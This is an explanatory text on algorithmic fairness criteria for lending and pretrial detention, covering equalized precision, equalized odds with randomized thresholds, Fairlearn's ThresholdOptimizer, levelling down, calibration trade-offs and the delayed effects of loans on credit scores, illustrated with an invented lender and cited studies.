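Precision, also called positive predictive value, is for the lender the share of accepted borrowers who repay. Equalizing it across groups can produce strange rules.

To close the gap between Group A's 78% and Group B's 63%, the lender has to become stricter with Group B or more lenient with Group A. The solution with the fewest mistakes, 439, does both. In Group B the lender accepts only band 4, where 73% repay, and in Group A it accepts all of bands 3 and 4 and about 28% of band 2. This leaves Group B much worse off. Its selection rate, already the lower of the two, falls from 0.32 to 0.11, while Group A's rises from 0.45 to 0.52.

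Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, expect this pattern wherever one group's scores are generally higher than another's. They found that equalizing precision on the COMPAS data led to more lenient treatment of white defendants. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, got a similar result with their own model of the same data. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, their best rule detained white defendants above a 52% risk of reoffending and everyone else above 49%.

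Baumann and colleagues showed that a decision-maker who must equalize precision may do best by rejecting a group's most promising members. Suppose a bank has fixed the precision it wants. The average profit per loan is then fixed too, so if loans are profitable at that precision, the bank wants to make as many as it can. If the target is above a group's base rate, the bank starts with the best applicants and works down until the average repayment rate falls to the target. If the target is below the base rate, lending to everyone would still leave precision too high. The bank then has to lower precision while losing as few customers as possible, so it turns away the people most likely to repay.

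In one of their simulations, a bank earns 7 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, so without a fairness rule it would lend to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. In the larger group 39% repay, and in the other group, a tenth of the size, 60% repay. To equalize precision most profitably, the bank lends to members of the larger group with more than a 37% chance of repaying and to members of the smaller group with *less* than an 84% chance. In each group, 56% of the loans are then repaid. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, the most profitable way to equalize precision was to lend above a cut-off in both groups, 44% for the group with the lower repayment rate and 8% for the other.

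Sometimes no rule can equalize precision. Canetti and colleagues give the example of a score that assigns everyone their group's base rate. The score is perfectly calibrated, but precision in each group equals that group's base rate no matter whom the lender picks. If both groups have the same set of possible score values, separate thresholds can achieve any common precision between the higher of the two base rates and the top score.

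A stricter criterion, called sufficiency, also equalizes the false omission rate, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Thresholds often can't equalize both this rate and precision, even when the groups have the same score values and the same base rate. For example, a score might be almost always right in one group and give nearly everyone in the other a 50% chance. Any sensible cut-off in the first group will have high precision and a low false omission rate, and no cut-off in the second can match both. Canetti and colleagues address this by letting the algorithm decline to decide some cases. Someone else must then decide those cases, and the equality covers only the cases the algorithm decides.

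Benger and Ligett solve the problem while deciding every case, for scores that take finitely many values and are calibrated within each group. A group's base rate equals m × precision + (1 − m) × false omission rate, where m is its selection rate. By varying m and selecting the highest scores first, they trace the boundary of the pairs of precision and false omission rate that the group can reach. The lender needs a pair that both groups can reach, and the best one lies on the boundary of the overlap. This pair is usually on only one group's boundary, so the lender has to perform worse than it could in the other group, which it does by mixing its threshold with a lottery that ignores the score. Some people are then rejected while lower-scoring members of their own group are selected. Baumann and colleagues had already proved, for continuous scores, that this happens in every group but one.

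On COMPAS, requiring sufficiency lowered the best rule's accuracy only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.7%. The best rule that met sufficiency was very close to a pair of plain cut-offs, 7 and above for white defendants and 6 and above for the rest. COMPAS already approximately satisfied sufficiency. Benger and Ligett also estimated a single reoffending rate for each score, which assumes that a score means the same in both groups. The lender in the example couldn't assume this, and would first have to replace each band with the group's own repayment rate for that band.

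### Partial equality

An institution may choose to narrow a gap rather than close it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that thresholds are still the best rules when the rates are allowed to differ by some fixed amount. If the lender allows a gap of 0.10 between true positive rates, it accepts applicants in Group B's band 2 with probability 1/3 and makes 420 mistakes. Narrowing the gap from its original 0.20 adds one mistake per percentage point.

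Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study the Pareto frontier of such compromises, which consists of the rules where a decision-maker can't improve either fairness or profit without reducing the other. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies a fixed threshold for each group to the true probability of the good outcome. The result holds for any single measure of fairness built from the groups' average benefits, but not for criteria such as equalized odds that combine two measures. Finding the frontier requires only the distribution of the true probabilities in each group. A decision-maker can try a grid of thresholds and keep the combinations that no other combination beats.

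Here, too, the best rule for a group can be to accept people *below* a cut-off. This happens when fairness depends on how much a decision benefits or harms the person. A medical treatment may save patients who have a disease and harm those who don't, and a loan can hurt a borrower who defaults on it. In one example, Wilms and Heitz give a person +1 for a positive decision that turns out well and −1 for one that turns out badly, while the decision-maker gains 1 or loses 0.5. Suppose the decision-maker has to reduce the average benefit of the better-off group. If it refuses someone who is certain to succeed, it loses 1 and removes 1 unit of benefit. If it refuses someone with a 60% chance of success, it loses 0.4 but removes only 0.2 units, which is twice the loss per unit. The decision-maker therefore loses less by refusing the people most likely to succeed. Few people would call that a fair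 way to reach equality, but a criterion that only compares averages can't rule it out.

Separate thresholds can also appear without anyone setting them. Wilms and Heitz examined a training method that balances accuracy against equal selection rates without using group membership as an input. On US census data about income, the trained model behaved much as if it had a lower cut-off for one group than for the other, though the cut-offs weren't sharp. They describe this result as anecdotal, but it fits their theorem that a method that looks for the best compromise should end up close to the best rules.

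### The cost in pretrial detention

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the practical drawbacks of fairness criteria using records of 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had collected the records for its COMPAS investigation. They trained their own risk model on every available feature except race. Each rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

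Compared with a single threshold, demographic parity increased the estimated violent crime committed by released defendants by 9%, and equal opportunity increased it by 7%. The single threshold would have released 17% of the people detained under demographic parity and 14% of those detained under equal opportunity. Requiring equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions increased estimated violent crime by 4%. But the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

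Corbett-Davies and colleagues lean towards a single threshold, though they say it is unclear which policy is best in any given case. A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard, whereas with separate thresholds a court may release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white defendant. They also argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unequal standards, because error rates depend on how risk is distributed on either side of the threshold and can differ even when two groups have the same average risk. In their simulation of two such groups, the one with more very risky members had both a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate. They suggest that a court can reduce the harm without separate thresholds by collecting better data, detaining fewer people overall, or replacing jail with supervision in the community.

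This argument is strongest when the score is equally informative for everyone. When it isn't, as for the lender's Group B, a common standard most hurts reliable people whose scores don't reflect their reliability. Cole had made the same point about test scores.

The measured losses also depend on what one counts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues score a rule by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount for each person it detains. All violent crimes count the same, and so do all detentions, although they acknowledge that jailing a child's only caretaker does more harm than jailing someone without children. Their measure also leaves out long-term effects. They suggest that favouring minority applicants for loans might eventually distribute wealth more productively and make up for past underinvestment, which a count of defaults would miss. The data record arrests, and heavier policing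 of one group can lead to more arrests for the same behaviour. They consider this less of a problem for violent crime, where the racial make-up of those arrested roughly matches victims' reports.

A court that fixes its detention rate at 30% also implicitly decides how many violent crimes a detention must be expected to prevent to be worthwhile. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that each detention rate corresponds to exactly one such number. Under a single threshold, that number equals the risk of the lowest-risk person detained.

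People disagree widely about how much weight to give each mistake, and the choice makes a large difference. In their COMPAS model, Baumann and colleagues found that the best single threshold was a 50% risk of reoffending when wrongful detention and wrongful release counted equally. It rose to 85% when wrongful detention counted ten times as much, and fell to 15% when wrongful release did. At the 85% threshold, 92% of both white and non-white detainees would have reoffended, without any adjustment. At 15%, the shares were 42% and 50%. So the weight a court gives each mistake affects both the size of the gap and the loss from closing it. The increases of 7% and 9% assume the weights implied by detaining 30% of defendants, and they are measured against the researchers' own best rule, not the decisions Florida judges made.

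## Equalizing both error rates with randomized thresholds

Equal opportunity equalizes only one of the two error rates. In the lender's best solution under that criterion, 70% of repayers in each group get a loan, but 40% of Group B's defaulters also get one, compared with 20% of Group A's. Equalized odds requires the lender to equalize both rates. Separate cut-offs for each group can rarely do this, so the lender usually has to decide some applications partly by chance.

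### Where two ROC curves meet

Fixed cut-offs give equalized odds only where the groups' ROC curves meet, and the lender's two curves meet only at the corners. Hardt and colleagues point out that even when two curves cross away from the corners, the crossing may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of mistake. With three or more groups, the curves are very unlikely to all cross at the same point there.

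Equalizing both error rates would be easier if Group B's repayers and defaulters scored just as Group A's do, only 20 points lower. The score would then separate repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, so the curves would coincide, and cut-offs 20 points apart would give equalized odds without randomization. Separate cut-offs can correct a score that runs too low for one group, but not one that is less informative about that group, as the actual score is for Group B.

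### Mixing cut-offs

Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant in Group A. On heads it accepts only band 4, a rule that would put the group at (0.05, 0.40) if applied to everyone. On tails it accepts bands 2 to 4, which would put the group at (0.50, 0.90). Each rate is then the average of the two, which puts the group at (0.275, 0.65), halfway along the straight line between the points. The lender accepts everyone in band 4, half of those in bands 2 and 3, and no one in band 1. With a biased coin it can reach any other point on the line.

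Mixtures like this can reach every point in the curve's convex hull, the smallest shape that contains the curve and all the straight lines between its points. If a curve bulges upwards, as both of the lender's curves do, the hull is the area between the curve and the diagonal. Hardt and colleagues note that two cut-offs are enough to reach any point in the hull, which is true when the score is continuous. If the score has only a few coarse bands, a point inside the hull can require a mixture of three cut-offs.

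Two groups can share a point only if it lies in both hulls, so the rules that satisfy equalized odds correspond to the hulls' intersection. The best of these points is always on the upper-left edge, where the lender can't raise the true positive rate without also raising the false positive rate. At each false positive rate, this edge follows whichever group's curve is lower, so the group with the worst predictions at that rate limits the true positive rate the lender can achieve for everyone.

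### When the vendor supplies only yes or no

Some vendors return a recommendation instead of a score. The lender can still adjust it by granting a "yes" with probability u and a "no" with probability v. If a group's false and true positive rates under the vendor's answers are f and t, its new rates are

false positive rate = f × u + (1 − f) × v

true positive rate = t × u + (1 − t) × v.

As u and v vary between 0 and 1, these points fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (f, t), (1, 1) and (1 − f, 1 − t). Reversing every answer gives the last corner, which helps only if the vendor's answers are worse than chance.

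With two groups the lender has four probabilities to choose. Hardt and colleagues show that the best choice is the solution of a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimize and the constraints are linear, and which standard software solves quickly. All its coefficients come from the joint distribution. Suppose the lender's vendor says "yes" to bands 3 and 4 and "no" to the rest. Granting every "yes" in Group A brings in 350 repayers and 100 defaulters, which means 250 fewer mistakes than refusing them all. Granting every "no" brings in 150 repayers and 400 defaulters, or 250 more mistakes. With the same sums for Group B, the lender minimizes

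700 − 250u(A) + 250v(A) − 40u(B) + 140v(B)

subject to equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates:

0.2u(A) + 0.8v(A) = 0.2u(B) + 0.8v(B)

0.7u(A) + 0.3v(A) = 0.5u(B) + 0.5v(B).

The solution follows the vendor's answers exactly in Group B, with u = 1 and v = 0. In Group A it sets u to 0.68 and v to 0.08. The lender makes 510 mistakes.

### The lender's solution

Seeing all four bands usually helps, because a score with more values has a larger hull, but it makes no difference in this example. Group B's curve is lower everywhere, so the best common point must be one of its corners. At a common point (f, t), the lender accepts 800f defaulters and refuses 700(1 − t) repayers.

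| Common point (false positive rate, true positive rate) | Defaulters accepted | Repayers refused | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| (0.05, 0.20) | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| (0.20, 0.50) | 160 | 350 | 510 |
| (0.50, 0.80) | 400 | 140 | 540 |
| (1, 1) | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The best point is (0.20, 0.50), where Group B already was under the single cut-off, so nothing changes for Group B. The lender can move Group A there from (0.20, 0.70) by accepting people in bands 3 and 4 with probability 0.68 and people in bands 1 and 2 with probability 0.08. It then makes 306 loans among the 450 people in the upper bands and 44 among the 550 in the lower ones. It still lends to 100 of Group A's defaulters, but the number of repayers it accepts falls from 350 to 250.

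Mistakes therefore rise from 410 to 510, and the extra 100 are all refusals of people in Group A who would have repaid. Demographic parity led to 423 mistakes and equal opportunity led to 430.

### Allowing a small gap

Much of this loss comes from requiring the error rates to be exactly equal. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give a linear program that finds the best rule when the groups' error rates may differ by up to a chosen amount r. They needed it for a large comparison of fairness methods because popular software had no efficient way to allow such a difference.

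The variables are a false positive rate FPR(g) and a true positive rate TPR(g) for each group g. With C and K again as the costs of a bad loan and a wrongful refusal, the program minimizes

C × P(Y = 0) × FPR + K × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR),

where FPR and TPR are the rates for all applicants together. The overall FPR is the average of the groups' rates weighted by each group's share of the defaulters, and the overall TPR is the average weighted by each group's share of the repayers. There are two sets of constraints:

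- each group's point (FPR(g), TPR(g)) lies in that group's own convex hull;
- for every pair of groups, the false positive rates differ by at most r, and so do the true positive rates.

The groups no longer have to share a point, so neither group's point has to lie inside the other's hull. Setting r to 0 restores the strict problem.

The weights P(Y = 0) and P(Y = 1) are the shares of all applicants who default and who repay. Hardt and colleagues left them out of their objective for the strict problem, which can change the answer unless the user builds them into the costs. With C and K both equal to 1, the unweighted sum is 0.70 at both (0.20, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.80), but the lender would make 30 more mistakes at the second point because its records contain more defaulters than repayers.

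Solving the program for the lender at several values of r gives these results.

| Permitted gap | Group A | Group B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.50) | (0.20, 0.50) | 510 |
| 0.05 | (0.15, 0.55) | (0.20, 0.50) | 460 |
| 0.10 | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.30, 0.60) | 420 |
| 0.15 | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.25, 0.55) | 415 |
| 0.20 | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.20, 0.50) | 410 |

The first five percentage points of permitted gap prevent 50 mistakes, and the last five prevent only 5. A permitted gap of 0.10 leads to the same rule as allowing that gap in true positive rates alone. Under this rule, the lender accepts bands 3 and 4 in both groups and a third of band 2 in Group B. Group A now loses nothing, and Group B's repayers are more likely to get a loan than under the single cut-off.

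Allowing a gap between the groups' error rates can also make randomization unnecessary. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a gap of 0.05 lets every group move up to the edge of its own hull, where fixed cut-offs are enough. With the same gap, the lender still needs to randomize in Group A, because (0.15, 0.55) is below that group's curve. At 0.10, the only randomization left is in Group B's band 2, and a finer score would remove it.

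### Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer

Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit, implements the strict version as ThresholdOptimizer. The user supplies a model, past cases with their groups and outcomes, a fairness criterion, and a performance measure to maximize. For equalized odds, the tool computes each group's ROC curve, finds the lowest curve at each false positive rate, and picks the point on this lower edge with the best overall performance.

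Each group then gets a rule that uses randomness in up to two ways. One is to mix two cut-offs to reach the point on the group's own curve directly above the chosen point. The other is to move the group down to the chosen point by ignoring the score with a certain probability and tossing a biased coin instead. The coin's chance of a "yes" is the same for all groups and equals the false positive rate at the chosen point, so the tosses lower a group's true positive rate without changing its false positive rate.

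For the lender's Group A, the point on the curve directly above (0.20, 0.50) is (0.20, 0.70). The tool would ignore the score for 40% of applicants and give each of them a 20% chance of a loan. The true positive rate would be 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50. An applicant in band 3 or 4 would have a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.68 chance of a loan, and an applicant in band 1 or 2 would have a 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 chance. The linear program gives the same chances.

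In an example from Fairlearn's documentation, a model predicts whether diabetes patients will be readmitted to hospital. To equalize both error rates across racial categories, Fairlearn ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients, 31% of Hispanic patients, 11% of African American patients and 7% of Caucasian patients, and instead predicts readmission for each of them with 51% probability. Asian patients have the highest ROC curve, so Fairlearn most often discards the scores of the group that the model predicts best.

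Fairlearn's developers warn that a rule that may give anyone a positive prediction, whatever their score, is unacceptable in some applications. They also say that fully satisfying a fairness criterion often lowers accuracy significantly. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for documenting bias mitigation methods, cites earlier research in which practitioners sometimes preferred a method that improves fairness without guaranteeing it. Cruz and Hardt's package, error-parity, lets the user set how much disparity to allow.

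### Levelling down

Under strict equalized odds, Group A's repayers get 100 fewer loans and Group B gains nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, and they have long cited it against the view that equality is all that matters. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that methods for making models fair often produce levelling down without anyone having defended it.

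They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can help Black patients by also flagging those the system rated low-risk with the least confidence. This catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and at some point there are too many. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only if it stops flagging some white patients, which leaves more of their cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

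To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from Fairlearn and a similar toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360. With both toolkits, the examples reached parity partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. The researchers acknowledge that the examples don't show whether this loss was avoidable, because the worse-off group's rate rose in the same runs. The lender's case is clearer because no one in Group B gains. The researchers also found that fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, which would hide the fall in Group A's true positive rate from 0.70 to 0.50.

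Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute the problem to pursuing both equal rates and the greatest possible accuracy. The example supports this, because the lender could also satisfy equalized odds at (0.40, 0.70), a point on Group B's curve. Group A's repayers would keep their 70% chance of a loan on average, Group B's would rise from 50% to 70%, and the lender would make 530 mistakes, only 20 more than at the "best" point. The lender would lose money by accepting 40% of defaulters in each group, and the loans might harm some of those defaulters.

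Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach at least a certain rate, so lowering another group's rate doesn't help to meet it. If the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 0.60 in each group, it gets the same rule as when it permits a gap of 0.10, with 420 mistakes. A minimum of 0.70 gives the equal opportunity solution, with 430 mistakes. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that levelling up typically reduces accuracy more than standard methods do for the same degree of equality. Levelling up also can't give Group B the same pair of rates as Group A, (0.20, 0.70), because that point is above Group B's curve and no rule based on this score can reach it.

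Hardt and colleagues defend the strict criterion as an incentive to build better models. Suppose better data raised Group B's curve to match Group A's. Under a single cut-off, the lender's mistakes would fall by 40, from 410 to 370. Under equalized odds they would fall by 140, from 510 to 370, so the same improvement would prevent three and a half times as many mistakes. However, a better score for Group A alone would prevent none under equalized odds, since the lender couldn't use it.

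Mittelstadt and colleagues accept part of this defence. A developer could temporarily lower performance for the better-served group so that a company can't profit from a model that works badly for others. This would put the most pressure on the company when that group makes up most of its customers. They add that enforcing a fairness measure doesn't create this pressure by itself, since someone must notice the gap and act on it. A lender that buys its scores can't fix the model alone, and in cancer screening, delay would mean missed diagnoses for patients. The incentive is a reason to use strict equality for a limited time when someone involved can improve the model. Otherwise, allowing a limited gap or setting a minimum rate does less harm.

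### Unequal chances for similar people

Randomized thresholds can treat people with almost the same score very differently. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the TransUnion credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, which range from 0 to 100. In the equalized-odds solution it examines, a white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan and one with a score of 25 has a 50% chance, although their risks of default are nearly the same. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 has the same 50% chance as the one with 25, who is 6.6 times more likely to default.

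The two groups also face different lotteries. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance of a loan, and no white applicant has that chance at any score. Small and colleagues propose a criterion called equalised individual odds, which requires that any chance of acceptance available at some score in one group also be available at some score in the other. The lender's solution violates this criterion. Everyone in Group B's band 3, where 57% repay, gets a loan, while people in Group A's band 4, where 89% repay, have a 68% chance.

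Their remedy keeps two cut-offs for each group but lets the chance of acceptance rise smoothly from 0 at the lower one to 1 at the upper one. The curve consists of two polynomial pieces, and they choose the cut-offs and the point where the pieces join so that the decisions still meet equalized odds. They tried four curve shapes on the credit data, and accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points in each group for which they reported it. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. Results were similar on COMPAS with four groups defined by race and sex.

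A smooth curve can still be steep. With straight-line pieces, one more point of credit score raises a white applicant's chance by at most 4 percentage points but a black applicant's by as much as 22. Two people with identical scores can also get different answers. Small and colleagues compare people only within a group, because they consider people who differ in the protected attribute too different to count as similar. Their method therefore doesn't address unequal treatment of a white applicant and a black applicant with the same score.

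A lender with coarse bands can make similar improvements, because many rules put a group at the same point. Each row of this table gives Group A's chances of a loan under a rule that puts the group at (0.20, 0.50).

| Rule for Group A | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gradual | 0 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Band 4 always accepted | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1 |

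All three rules produce 350 mistakes in Group A. The gradual rule follows the score most closely. Under it, a better band always means a better chance of a loan, no one in band 1 gets a loan by luck, and the largest jump between neighbouring bands falls from 60 percentage points to 27.5. The last rule uses no lottery for the best applicants but treats band 3 almost like band 1. The lender has to choose between the rules on grounds other than equalized odds.

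### What happens to calibration

Randomizing also makes decisions less informative about who will repay. In Group A, the share of accepted borrowers who repay falls from 78% to 71%, and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid rises from 27% to 38%. In Group B, the shares stay at 63% and 29%. Refused applicants from Group A would therefore now be more likely to repay, on average, than those from Group B.

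The score itself doesn't change, so a lender can still use each group's repayment rates to forecast losses. The difficulty is greater when an institution passes on a risk figure for someone else to interpret, as when judges interpret COMPAS scores. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) points out that if the same figure means different things for black and white defendants, judges have a reason to consider race when they read it. The paper therefore looks for the condition closest to equalized odds that a calibrated score can satisfy.

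For scores that are probabilities, the generalized false positive rate is the average score of people with the bad outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is one minus the average score of people with the good outcome. Equalizing both rates across groups means meeting the two balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, which an imperfect calibrated score can't do when base rates differ. It can still equalize one of the two rates, or one weighted combination of them.

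Pleiss and colleagues equalize the chosen rate by withholding information. In the group with better predictions, they replace a person's score with the group's base rate, with probability

α = (rate in the other group − rate in this group) / (rate using the base rate alone − rate in this group).

The score remains calibrated, because a group given its base rate has the good outcome at exactly that rate.

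To apply this, the lender first replaces each band with the group's repayment rate in that band. The generalized false negative rate is then 0.35 in Group A and 0.52 in Group B. Withholding every score in Group A, so that everyone gets the base rate of 0.50, would raise that group's rate only to 0.50, so withholding scores cannot close the gap. If Group B's rate were 0.42, the lender could match it by withholding the scores of about 47% of Group A. The generalized false positive rates are already almost equal, at about 0.35.

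Pleiss and colleagues prove that, given the best available scores, no other calibrated method makes fewer errors under the same constraint. They still consider the outcome unsatisfactory because the method makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and it discards information about people chosen at random. They doubt that doctors or courts would accept that.

In their experiments, equalizing false negatives between women and men in predictions of income widened the gap in false positives. In predictions of heart disease for middle-aged and older adults, a weighted combination of the two errors was already nearly equal, so keeping the scores calibrated did little harm. With COMPAS, they could not equalize false positives while keeping the scores calibrated, because the scores for white defendants would have had to be less informative than the base rate. They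 advise practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates in most cases. They think the most meaningful improvement to COMPAS would be better predictions for black defendants, from more data or more relevant features.

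## What the thresholds do to lenders and borrowers

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on real credit scores in 2016, and later researchers used the same data to study what happens to borrowers after the decision. The data are 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had gathered for its report to Congress. The scores, which TransUnion called TransRisk scores, run from 300 to 850. According to Responsibly's *Demo*, a tutorial for a Python fairness toolkit, people often call them FICO scores because they are based on a proprietary FICO model.

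### The 2003 credit scores

The case study compares Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. A person counts as a defaulter if they fall at least 90 days behind on any account within the following 18 to 24 months. For each group, Hardt and colleagues had only its size, its score distribution and its non-default rate at each score, not the features used to compute the scores.

To compare profits, Hardt and colleagues needed a break-even point. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, and 18% of people at that score defaulted on some account, so the researchers assumed that a lender makes money on anyone with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. One default then cancels the profit on 82/18, or about 4.6, repaid loans. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

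| Rule | How it sets the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group's cut-off is the score at which 82% of its members do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everyone, at the score where 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | For equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | For equal true and false positive rates, with some randomization | 80.2% |
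| Demographic parity | For equal selection rates | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule earns the lender almost as much as the maximum-profit rule, which suggests that a given score near the cut-off meant about the same risk in every group. Under both rules, black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid.

Equal opportunity closes this gap and costs the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit. It also makes loans easier to get for minority defaulters than for white defaulters, because the score is less accurate for minority groups. The same happened with Group B's defaulters in the invented example.

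Demographic parity overcorrects: Black people who would repay qualify more easily than other groups' repayers, and the lender loses 30.2% of its maximum profit, over four times as much as under equal opportunity. For the invented lender, demographic parity cost slightly less than equal opportunity. It becomes expensive when repayment rates differ widely between groups, and in that example they are fairly close.

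### Why equalized odds costs so much

Equalized odds costs the lender 19.8% of its maximum profit. The scores distinguish people who repay from people who default most accurately among white people, but the lender can't use that accuracy because equalized odds holds every group to the accuracy of the worst-predicted one. The lender also lends more cautiously than under equal opportunity, so people who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan in every group, including minorities.

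Under equalized odds, the size of the worst-predicted group makes little difference to the number of extra mistakes. Suppose the invented lender's Group B had 50 members instead of 500. Equal opportunity would then add 2 mistakes instead of 20, because its extra mistakes are all in Group B. Equalized odds would still add 100, because they are all in Group A. Hardt and colleagues see this as a strong incentive to improve predictions for small groups.

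Equalized odds can also make a lender much more cautious than it did in the case study. If a default cost the invented lender four times what a repaid loan earned, lending to everyone in band 4 would still be profitable, but under equalized odds its best option would be to lend to nobody.

### How far the numbers carry

The profit figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the scores are more than twenty years old and the definition of default is very broad. At the 620 cut-off, 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but only about 2% of new loans ended in default. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

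The profit function also assumes that every repaid loan earns the same amount and every default loses the same amount, whatever the size of the loan or the interest rate. The profit shares depend on the ratio between these amounts, which comes from a conventional cut-off rather than any lender's accounts. A real lender could charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. The study is therefore better evidence of why the criteria differ in cost than of how much any of them would cost a lender today.

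### When loans lower later scores

Profit says little about what a loan does to the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending and its effect on credit scores. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused leaves it unchanged. For someone whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change from getting a loan is

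75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A group's average score therefore rises as the lender works down from its best applicants, peaks when the chance of repayment reaches two-thirds, and then falls. If the lender goes far enough down, the group ends up with a lower average score than if it had received no loans. Liu and colleagues call this "active harm" and the whole path the "outcome curve".

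In the invented lender's Group B, only band 4 has a repayment rate above two-thirds. Lending only to that band, which is 11% of the group, raises the group's average score by 1.5 points. If the lender extends loans into band 3, the gain falls to zero by the time 18% of the group has a loan. Lending to everyone would lower the average by 60 points.

Liu and colleagues assume that a bank requires a higher chance of repayment than the two-thirds at which the borrower breaks even, because it can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, for example, the bank requires 80%. Under this assumption, a bank that maximizes profit never causes active harm, but a fairness criterion can, because it may require the bank to lend to people below both break-even points.

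This is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small. Suppose the hypothetical lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and Group A has 2,000 members instead of 1,000. In the table, one unit of profit is what the lender earns on one repaid loan.

| Rule | Share of Group B with a loan | Average change in Group B's scores | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off (band 4) | 0.11 | +1.5 | 180 |
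| Demographic parity | 0.225 | −1.0 | 114 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.25 | −1.5 | 100 |

The lender has so many good customers in Group A that it would rather make bad loans in Group B than turn those customers away. When Group A is its original size, the most profitable way to meet demographic parity is to lend to 11% of each group. Group B then keeps its gain of 1.5 points, and Group A gets about half as many loans as under the single cut-off.

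Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on the 2003 scores for black and white people. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of the black group. Equal opportunity did not, and had nearly the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank was already so strict that none of the rules did active harm.

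Equal opportunity isn't always the safer criterion, as the table shows. Liu and colleagues prove that it is safer under certain conditions, including that the two groups' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift up or down. But if a disadvantaged group starts with a lower selection rate and a higher true positive rate, equal opportunity leads the bank to lend less to that group than it would without any fairness rule. Demographic parity never has this effect on a group with a lower selection rate.

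The 75 and 150 points are assumed, not estimated from borrowers' records. The two-thirds break-even point depends on them and on the assumption that being refused does no harm. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can lower a person's score slightly, and the harm could be greater for someone who needed the money to train for a job. Their model also covers only one round. Over longer periods, they expect changes in the wider economy to matter more than the bank's rule.

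The case for looser thresholds is stronger when a bank underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay. The bank then lends the group less than would be profitable, so a fairness criterion can increase lending further before it starts to do harm.

If a bank can predict how loans will change people's scores, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table's example, that means lending to band 4 and stopping there. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, a training algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a classifier with unfair long-term effects below a level the user chooses. Both approaches require information about what happens to people after a decision, which the joint distribution of score, group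 and outcome doesn't contain.

### When lenders gain from looser thresholds

The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats Liu and colleagues' model as a case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the population it makes predictions about. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo use that theory to ask when a fairer rule would also have been better for the lender.

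Their argument depends on people coming back for a second loan. Suppose an applicant is exactly at the lender's break-even point, so the first loan earns nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, their score falls and the lender refuses them next time, which costs it nothing. The lender therefore does better by making the first loan than by refusing it, and may gain by going slightly below the break-even point. At that point, the expected gain from the second loan is

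cost of a default × (chance of repaying the second loan, after repaying the first − break-even chance).

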